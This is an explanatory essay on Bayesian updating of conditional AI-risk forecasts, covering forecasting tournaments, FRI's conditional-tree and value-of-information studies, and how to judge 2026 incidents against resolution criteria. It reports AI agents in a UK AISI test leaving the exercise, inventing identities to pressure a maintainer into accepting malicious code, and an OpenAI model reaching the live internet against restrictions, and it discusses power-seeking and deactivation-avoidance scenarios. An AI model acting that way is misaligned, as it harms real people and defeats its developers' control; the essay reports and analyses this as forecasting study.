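# Updating conditional forecasts about AI after a surprising event

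## What a conditional forecast is and what a surprise does to it

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and a conditional forecast of 25% if an AI system causes a serious incident before 2030. Forecasters write a conditional forecast as P(U|C), which is read "the probability of U given C". U is the ultimate question, the distant outcome that people care about, and C is the condition, a nearer event relevant to it.

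Conditional forecasts are useful because we can't check a forecast about 2100 for decades, but we will know by 2030 whether the incident has happened. If it has, a forecaster who wrote down P(U|C) beforehand has already worked out what to believe about U. The hard case is a surprise, an event to which the forecaster had given a low probability. The arithmetic is old and short but easy to get wrong, mostly because people confuse how surprising an event is with how much evidence it provides.

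### Degrees of belief

The 10% is a credence, or degree of belief, which measures how strongly a person expects AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. There are no comparable past centuries from which to calculate it as a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most philosophers who use them accept.

The first requires credences to behave like probabilities, so the chances of all the possibilities must add up to 1. Someone who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its negation, and bets accordingly, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

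The second norm, conditionalization, is a rule for how credences should change when a believer learns that something has happened. The believer sets the credence in every possibility that the news rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add to 1 again. The credence before the news is called the prior, and the credence after it is called the posterior.

The conditional probability P(U|C) is the probability of U supposing that C is true. It equals the probability that U and C both happen, divided by the probability of C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so the chance conditional on being that old was 8.2%. The reverse conditional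 probability, that someone who died was 75 or over, was 57%. It is easy to confuse the two directions when forecasting AI. A serious incident might be very likely in any future that ends in catastrophe, while catastrophe remains unlikely after a serious incident.

*Conditionalization*, a handbook chapter on the second norm, motivates it with the idea that what people believe after learning something should reflect what they believed when they only supposed it. A forecaster who gave an outcome a 25% chance on the supposition of an incident should still give it 25% after learning that the incident has happened. This holds only if the incident is all the forecaster has learned. A real incident also has a date, a cause and a company's response, and those details can be evidence too.

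### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is another route to the 25%, which starts from how well each hypothesis predicted the event. It is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(C|U) divided by P(C|not U), is how many times more probable the event C is if the hypothesis U is true than if it is false. If the prior is 10% and the ratio is three, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

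Counting gives the same answer. The table below sorts 1,000 imaginary futures by whether an incident happens and whether they end in catastrophe. The figures are invented, with an incident happening in 30% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 10% of the others.

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident before 2030 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| No incident | 70 | 810 | 880 |
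| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Once the incident happens, only the top row is left, and 30 of its 120 futures end badly.

The updated forecast depends heavily on the prior. The same event moves someone who started at 50% to 75%, and someone who started at 1% to just under 3%. The two can agree completely about what the incident means and still finish far apart, which is a reason to argue about likelihood ratios separately from conclusions. In some fields the ratio is close to a matter of fact. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and a laboratory can measure both. Nobody can measure such rates for AI catastrophes, so the likelihood ratio of three in the example is a judgement, and such a judgement is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

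### How strange an event is and how much it teaches

If we change the invented figures so that the incident happens in 3% of the catastrophic futures and 1% of the others, its overall probability falls from 12% to 1.2%. It would be far more surprising, but the likelihood ratio is still three and the posterior is still 25%. If it instead happens in 1% of both kinds of future, it is about as surprising as it was at 1.2%, but the ratio is one and the forecast should not change.

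Researchers who model surprise in the brain distinguish "puzzlement" surprise, how puzzling an observation is, from "enlightenment" surprise, how much it changes the observer's beliefs. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), which compares 18 mathematical measures of surprise, uses this division. The best-known puzzlement measure is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the event's probability. The main enlightenment measure is Bayesian surprise, a distance between the observer's beliefs before and after the observation.

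Television static shows the difference between how improbable an event is and how much an observer learns from it. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses this example, which comes from the researchers Itti and Baldi. Any particular frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its Shannon surprise is very high. But once viewers know the screen is showing static, they learn nothing from the next frame.

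Still, the intuition that shocking evidence should count for more has some basis. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes Shannon surprise for conflating probability with knowledge gained, but notes that the two families of measure often behave alike in practice. The textbook case is Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expeditions, which observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein's theory implied. The result surprised physicists and greatly strengthened the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more surprising such a result is, the more it should raise confidence in the hypothesis.

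That case is special because the theory guaranteed the result. When a hypothesis guarantees an event, its posterior probability is its prior divided by the event's probability. A 10% hypothesis rises to 20% if the event had a 50% chance, and to 80% if the event had a 12.5% chance. Views about AI risk rarely guarantee a specific event. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous will expect more incidents than someone who doesn't, but their view doesn't imply that a particular incident will happen in a particular year.

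When a hypothesis does not guarantee the event, the same division gives an upper limit. The event can multiply the hypothesis's probability by at most one over the event's own probability. For an event with a 1% chance, the limit is a factor of 100, so the forecast can change a lot, and the likelihood ratio determines how much it should. For an event with a 95% chance, the limit is a factor of 1.05. Such an event can raise a 10% forecast to at most 10.5% and cannot lower it below about 5.3%.

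An event with a 1% chance under both hypotheses cannot help the forecaster choose between them, but the forecaster may have left out a third hypothesis under which the event was likely. If so, the right response to the surprise is to reconsider the list of hypotheses, which is a separate step from multiplying odds.

### Conservation of expected evidence

An expected event moves a forecast so little because the forecaster has already counted on it. The table shows how. There is a 12% chance of an incident, after which the forecast will be 25%, and an 88% chance of no incident, after which it will be 70 out of 880, or just under 8%. Weight each by its probability and the sum is 3% plus 7%, which is the 10% that the forecaster started with. In symbols:

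P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be at 15% next year should be at 15% now.

The identity can also be used to check forecasts that people have made separately. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes someone who puts the ultimate question at about 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives the three numbers on the right-hand side, which combine to 13%. The post interprets the gap as a sign that considering the related event has changed the person's mind about the ultimate question.

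The possible changes in a forecast must average to zero, weighted by their probabilities, but they can differ in size. In the table, the forecast will most probably fall by two points, with a small chance of rising by fifteen. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives a more extreme example about the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon sent there carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon; on the other, the chance is zero. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and three new weapons are sent without a launch. This is weak evidence of safety, so confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. A launch would have raised it to 100%, but the chance of one was only about 3%, and that small chance of a large rise exactly offsets the large chance of a small fall.

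People also break the rule when they count every outcome as evidence for their own view. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of witch-trial victims and wrote about the trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. An observer of AI would make the same mistake by reading a model's bad behaviour in a safety test as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of concealment. Either reading might be defensible alone, but they cannot both raise the probability of danger, because the average of the possible posteriors would then be higher than the prior.

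The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has applied the rule to AI risk, notes that under it nobody should think their credence in something is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. So a person who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the risk whether they are really that sure.

### Tournaments, scores and superforecasters

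All of this keeps a forecaster consistent, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong, because a person can update correctly from a bad prior. Finding out who is right requires a record of clear forecasts, which ordinary expert talk doesn't provide. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that an expert who missed can always say the event nearly happened or will still happen.

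In a forecasting tournament, the organizers put the same precise questions to everyone, the participants answer in probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and the organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete. One sample question in *Two directions for research on forecasting* is whether the euro would fall below $1.20 in the next year. The winning programme was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year it put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in elite teams and called them superforecasters. The label now also covers people certified by Good Judgment Inc, a company that runs open tournaments. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the title mainly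 by forecasting geopolitics.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop weather forecasters from gaming the score instead of reporting what they thought. His original version runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives a simpler form for yes-or-no questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all the questions. This form runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

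Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. For a belief of 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 10%, 0.10 for announcing 0%, and 0.1125 for announcing 25%. If the penalty were the gap itself, the forecaster would do best by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%.

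The Brier score barely separates small probabilities from even smaller ones, which is a weakness when a surprising event happens. If one forecaster gave the event 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, although the second thought the event ten times less likely. A logarithmic score, which is the Shannon surprise of the outcome, separates them clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. Molly prefers the logarithmic score for general use but concedes that the two often don't differ much in practice.

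A conditional forecast P(U|C) can be scored only if C happens, and when U won't be resolved until 2100, the score comes too late to help anyone. Much of the evidence on how people handle such questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting on high-stakes issues and whose chief scientist is Tetlock. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and tried to persuade one another. One aim, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to learn whether people who are more accurate on short-run questions tend to hold particular views about long-run risks.

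The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to ask the same people new questions about AI in successive waves. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters as members; members of the public also answer. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first wave for the first time to compare each person's new answer with their old one.

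## Writing the branches before anything happens

The worked example used an invented incident, but a forecaster preparing for a real surprise has to choose which events deserve a conditional forecast, because there are far too many to cover. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method that FRI tried out between May 2022 and October 2023 for finding the events that matter. They argue that forecasting research had put a lot of work into finding accurate forecasters and comparatively little into choosing what to ask them.

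The method produces a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows the probability of later events if that branch comes true. The tree ends with the ultimate question, which in this study was whether AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. A condition is a crux if learning whether it came true would change someone's forecast of the ultimate question.

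### An hour with an expert

A tree starts with a one-to-one interview of about an hour. The interviewer explains the idea in ten minutes or less, then asks for the interviewee's probability for the ultimate question without probing the reasons. Many people are reluctant to give a number, so FRI's guide suggests telling them that a rough one will do. The number has to be unconditional, because an answer that begins "if we do nothing from this point on" is already a branch of the tree.

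The interviewer then picks a date, 2030 by default, and asks which event by then would most raise the interviewee's forecast. The event must be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's own judgement. After some brainstorming, the interviewer reads the list back, and the interviewee chooses the best candidate or joins two with "and" or "or". The interviewee adds detail and forecasts the probability of extinction if the event happened. They repeat this for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070, so that the events become increasingly strong signs of danger. Interviewers moved the dates for people who expected AI to advance quickly, and sometimes asked people who started with a very high forecast for reassuring events instead.

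The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They found the experts through the funder's recommendations and FRI's contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the median expert in FRI's earlier tournament, the XPT, put it at 3%. The questions therefore lean towards what people who already fear AI would find alarming.

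The interviewers also reported that they often ran out of time, and that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, duller ones, despite the 10% rule. They regretted not asking how probable each event was, because the ranking depends on those probabilities.

### From a worry to a question

Interviewees' ideas are usually too vague to forecast, so a team of question writers turned them into questions with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event counts as having happened. The writers drafted several versions of each idea and looked for cases where a version would resolve "yes" though nothing worrying had happened, or "no" though something had. They also moved thresholds when the answer looked too certain in advance.

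One interviewee imagined a warning shot, an incident that causes or reveals limited harm and that people take as a sign of greater danger. In this one, AI locks many people out of some important administrative part of their lives, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is feeble. The finished question, "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", resolves "yes" if any one of these things happens in some country by 2030:

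- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from their financial assets for a year or more, or do the same to domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP.
- AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.
- AI systems restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.
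- AI systems legally restrict more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

The writers noted existing figures beside several of the thresholds. For instance, laws against voting by convicted felons already exclude about 2.5% of the US voting-age population, about half the 5% threshold. But the criteria don't require a feeble response, which was part of the interviewee's worry. A government that froze a million accounts by mistake, then compensated everyone and banned the software, could still trigger a "yes".

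The "Power-seeking behavior warning shot" question has a different weakness, which is that it covers very different incidents. It resolves "yes" if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown at least one of seven behaviours. These include acquiring a large amount of computing power on its own initiative, taking over a bank account, trying to manipulate people into acting for it, hacking, spreading itself, and seizing or interfering with weapons. A failed attempt to manipulate an employee and the seizure of a weapons system both count. A forecast written beforehand has to average over all the ways the question could resolve "yes", but after a real incident the forecaster will know which one happened. They will still have to decide whether it meets the question's wording.

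### Value of information

The interviews yielded 75 questions. To rank them, FRI used the value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast, taking into account how likely each answer is. The formula in the appendix to McCaslin and colleagues is

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, if the forecast moves from p to q, it is

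D[q, p] = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the "Bayesian surprise" of the previous section, and it is zero if the forecast doesn't move. VOI is therefore the Bayesian surprise the forecaster expects from the answer. It also equals the improvement they expect in their logarithmic score on the ultimate question.

A raw VOI figure is hard to interpret, and it tends to be low for people who are already nearly certain. FRI therefore divides it by its maximum possible value, the VOI of being told whether U will happen. That maximum is the entropy of the forecast, −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). The result, called the percent of maximum VOI, is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that the answer should remove on average.

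*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sister project at FRI that provides two illustrations. The first is a person concerned about AI for whom the event would be good news, and the second is a sceptic for whom it would be bad news. The lower half of the table works through the formula.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now, P(U) | 25% | 1% |
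| Chance of the event, P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens, P(U\|C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't, P(U\|not C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| D if it happens | 0.1234 | 0.0175 |
| D if it doesn't | 0.0057 | 0.0023 |
| VOI | 0.0292 | 0.0053 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.562 | 0.056 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned person, the VOI is 0.2 × 0.1234 plus 0.8 × 0.0057. The first question is more than five times as informative as the second in absolute terms, but the second is nearly twice as informative relative to each person's initial uncertainty. Both are strong questions by the standards of this research, because Rosenberg and colleagues built the examples to match the best question they found for the median person on each side. Even a forecaster's best near-term question therefore typically removes only 5% to 10% of their uncertainty.

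VOI measures how much forecasters expect to learn from a question. If they are wrong about what an event would mean, a question about it can score highly and still be a poor guide to the risk.

### The questions that scored highest

Seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a similar record but no official title served as judges. Judging all 75 questions at 20 minutes each would have taken each of them 25 hours, so they first gave one-minute answers to the whole set. In that round, five FRI colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts' views stood in for the experts. The main survey then allowed about 20 minutes per question. Across the main survey and a follow-up, the forecasters judged 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

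Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in forty if there were no real difference). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

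Eleven concerned experts answered a shorter version of the survey. The table shows the five interview questions that the superforecasters found most informative, one that divided the two groups, and a popular platform question. The "multiplier" is the average factor by which a "yes" would change a superforecaster's forecast of extinction.

| Question | Deadline | Chance (superforecasters) | Multiplier | Percent of maximum VOI (superforecasters) | Percent of maximum VOI (experts) |
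|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Power-seeking behavior warning shot | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
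| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor (platform) | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The criteria for the first question are met only if AI systems kill more than a million people, either in one incident or in a series of related incidents within a year. A panel of experts must find that nobody in control intended it. Within two years, a panel must also find that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat over the following three years by less than 10%.

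The comparison with forecasting platforms is a little unfair, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. People on these platforms choose questions because the answers are interesting in themselves. The question of whether a language model can beat a top grandmaster at chess, for example, scored 0.00%, but nobody had proposed it as a sign of extinction.

A bigger problem is that some of the averages depend heavily on one person. One superforecaster gave the administrative warning shot a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question was worth 25% of the maximum. Without that person, the average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, which is still better than any of the platform questions but no longer near the top of the table. The position of the question about a million deaths also depended on one strong opinion. None of the differences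 between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The finding that questions from interviews did better than popular platform questions is better supported than the order of the questions in the table.

The question about aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how people can interpret the same event differently. An aligned system is roughly one that reliably does what its developers intend. For the concerned experts, reaching 2070 without an aligned AGI was the most informative event on the list, and a bad sign. For the superforecasters, it was mildly reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI to mean that there was probably no AGI. A question writer could have avoided this ambiguity by asking separately whether AGI exists and, if it does, whether it is aligned.

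### What the two sides would learn by 2030

The sister project, an adversarial collaboration, used the same tools to study a disagreement. In this format, people with opposing views work together to state each other's case fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI ran the project in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. It published the report in 2024. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

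Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited how policymakers and the public had responded to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4. The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

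The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. Some favourite topics of public debate had no informational value for the median person on either side. These included whether US economic growth would average 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Each side would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For sceptics, the best question was whether superforecasters had raised their median forecast of extinction to at least 5%, and for the concerned group it was whether three of five named alignment researchers had halved theirs. The answers would be of little use for planning, because they leave out what changed those people's minds.

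The event that would do most to bring the two sides together was a result from testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which runs such tests, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

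But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Their calculation uses a typical pair of opponents, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

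Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, which is one point, or 4.5%, less than today. The published reduction is 5.35% because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

A positive finding would push Yael and Blake further apart, because both would become more worried, Yael much more so. They are expected to converge only if evaluators find nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried. That outcome is likely, so it can't change her forecast much. Blake's forecast isn't expected to change much either because, as Carlsmith points out, a forecast has at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

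The two groups also had little reason to expect events by 2030 to settle their disagreement, because they disagreed mainly about what would happen later. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' median probabilities were 40% and 30%.

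### Red flags

VOI is a sensible way to decide which questions deserve attention in an ordinary year, but it's a poor guide to surprises because it multiplies an event's effect by its probability. In the example from the previous section, an incident with a 12% chance that would raise a forecast from 10% to 25% is worth about 4.1% of the maximum VOI. If the incident had a 1.2% chance, it would be worth about 0.35% and drop far down any ranking, even though it would still raise the forecast to 25% if it happened.

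FRI's procedure also disfavors rare events at two earlier steps. Interviewers asked for events at least 10% likely, and question writers adjusted the thresholds when an event looked too improbable. So the tree mostly leaves out events that would be surprising.

For this reason a forecaster should keep a second list, ranked only by how much each event would change the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call the bad events red flags and the good ones green flags. One red flag for the sceptics was "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this a chance of about 0.2% and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened, but its VOI for them was only about 0.01% of the maximum. The capability evaluation was another red flag for the sceptics. The concerned group gave an 11.5%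 chance to a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year, which would raise their median forecast from 25% to 40%. Their clearest green flag was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. They gave this a 5% chance, and it would lower their median to 2%.

A rare event can still have a high VOI if much of the risk a person forecasts comes from scenarios where it happens. The superforecaster who gave the administrative warning shot a 0.5% chance put the chance of extinction at 10% if that warning shot happened. Multiplying the two gives a 0.05% chance of both, which is half of that person's 0.1% forecast for extinction. In effect, they thought half of the futures ending in extinction would include this warning shot first.

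The same multiplication can check every red flag, because P(C) × P(U|C) can never be larger than P(U). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and says a certain incident would raise it to 25% implies that the incident has at most a 0.4% chance of happening. If that seems too low, one of the three numbers has to change, and it's better to find out which before the incident happens. Forecasters in the conditional-trees study often broke this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

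### How far to trust the numbers

When a reader asked why the experts thought an administrative warning shot would make extinction so much more likely, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which overlapped with these experts, would lower their forecasts after escalating warning shots. That is true for the version of the question on which people spent about an hour, where the median fell to 17%. On an earlier ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast after the same kind of event was 37%. The two wordings may have differed, but a conditional forecast that can change direction when people spend longer on it isn't reliable enough to use in an emergency.

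The conditional-trees study also gives reason to be wary of snap judgements. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the VOI of the superforecasters' one-minute answers and that of their 20-minute answers was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue had a VOI of zero for every superforecaster in the quick round, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slow round. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, though much of that probably reflects one person's extreme view of the million-deaths question in both rounds. The researchers also used the quick round to choose questions for the main survey, so they may have dropped some good ones. A question about AI buying goods and services on its own, which they had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

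Participants in the collaboration gave P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and the researchers calculated the other branch, P(U|not C), to be consistent with those three numbers. For example, one concerned participant put catastrophe at 30% and gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their forecasts, in which case the participant would drop to 15%. The forecast if they didn't must then be (30% − 20% × 15%) / 80%, or about 33.8%. This method guarantees consistency, but participants didn't have to consider what they would believe if 2030 arrived and the event had not happened. Any mistake in the first three numbers also affects the fourth. A forecaster writing a private tree can do better by estimating both branches separately and then checking that their probability-weighted average equals the current forecast.

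The prompt was also ambiguous. Participants had to give the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which could mean accounting for only the effect of the event or for everything the event would reveal about the world. For example, new AI regulation might reduce the risk but also be a sign that something frightening had led to it. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants used the second reading, which is the right one for updating on news. Under that reading, a higher forecast conditional on an event isn't evidence that the forecaster thinks the event itself does harm.

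Surprises may also come together, and forecasts for single events can't simply be multiplied. The adversarial collaboration collected no forecasts for combinations of events. The conditional-trees study did, but only from seven superforecasters and for four questions: the two warning shots, the million deaths and the extinction-level pathogens. Each person gave the probability of each of the 16 combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the risk of extinction that would follow. The group's average forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The 10.7 is smaller than the multiplier of 23 for the million deaths alone because the researchers calculated the two differently. The 23 is an average of each person's own ratio, so one person with a low starting forecast can dominate it. For the combinations,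 the researchers averaged the probabilities first.

By this last survey, in early 2024, two of the seven had raised their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. The researchers could not tell whether the events of the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios had caused the increases.

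## Deciding whether the event meets a condition

Before changing any probability, a forecaster has to decide whether what happened meets the forecast's condition. Two incidents from 2026 are good practice because both resemble conditions in the previous section's questions without clearly meeting them.

The first happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps without a person directing each one) left the exercise and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI listed. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities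 to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The second happened at OpenAI on 20 September, when a research model reached the live internet during training and then used a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant to restrict the model to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and retested the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

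### Checking the report

News outlets gave different causes for the September pause. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, attributed it to one event, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own report linked it to a separate event on 20 September. TechSpot's headline also mentioned a failed kill switch. A model preventing its developers from switching it off would be a serious warning sign, but a switch can also fail because it was badly built. A forecaster should check OpenAI's report for the reason before changing any forecast, and should count all articles based on that report as one piece of evidence.

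Both organisations were reporting their own failures. They had little reason to invent an embarrassing incident and more reason to play one down, so their accounts of what happened deserve more trust than their reassurances. AISI plans to have METR, the evaluation group from the previous section, review the incident independently.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts after four incidents of its own, and found no others as severe. If such searches find many old cases, the forecaster has learned that incidents were more common than anyone knew, not that they are becoming more common.

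### Letter and substance

Even carefully written resolution criteria can fail to capture the concern that prompted them. McCaslin and colleagues print each interviewee's original idea beside the finished question, which makes the gaps easy to see. One interviewee feared there would be no progress in public debate or regulation by 2030. The finished question resolves "yes" if private investment in AI is above $500 billion and growing by at least $30 billion a year, and if fewer than 70% of people in the median surveyed country think AI has been mostly bad for society. Governments could pass strict AI laws every year until 2030 and the question could still resolve "yes".

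The power-seeking question started as "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The finished version only requires the developers to try to disable the system after one of the listed behaviours, even if that behaviour wasn't the reason. AI companies regularly retire old models, so the question would arguably resolve "yes" if a company withdrew a model to save money, years after the model had tried to manipulate someone. It would not resolve "yes" if a system interfered with weapons and its developers decided to leave it running.

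Tournament forecasters have to follow a question's exact wording, because that determines their score. For beliefs about catastrophe, it matters more whether the event is the kind of thing the question was meant to capture. It's worth writing down a separate answer for each.

### Two meanings of the same "yes"

A conditional forecast averages over every kind of incident that would meet the condition, so two people can give different forecasts without disagreeing about any particular incident. Suppose two forecasters agree about what each kind of incident would mean and differ only in which kind they expect. The figures are invented.

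| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a "yes" is an alarming case | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that a "yes" is a technicality | 20% | 90% |
| Risk of catastrophe after an alarming case | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a technicality | 5% | 5% |
| Conditional forecast, P(U\|C) | 17% | 6.5% |

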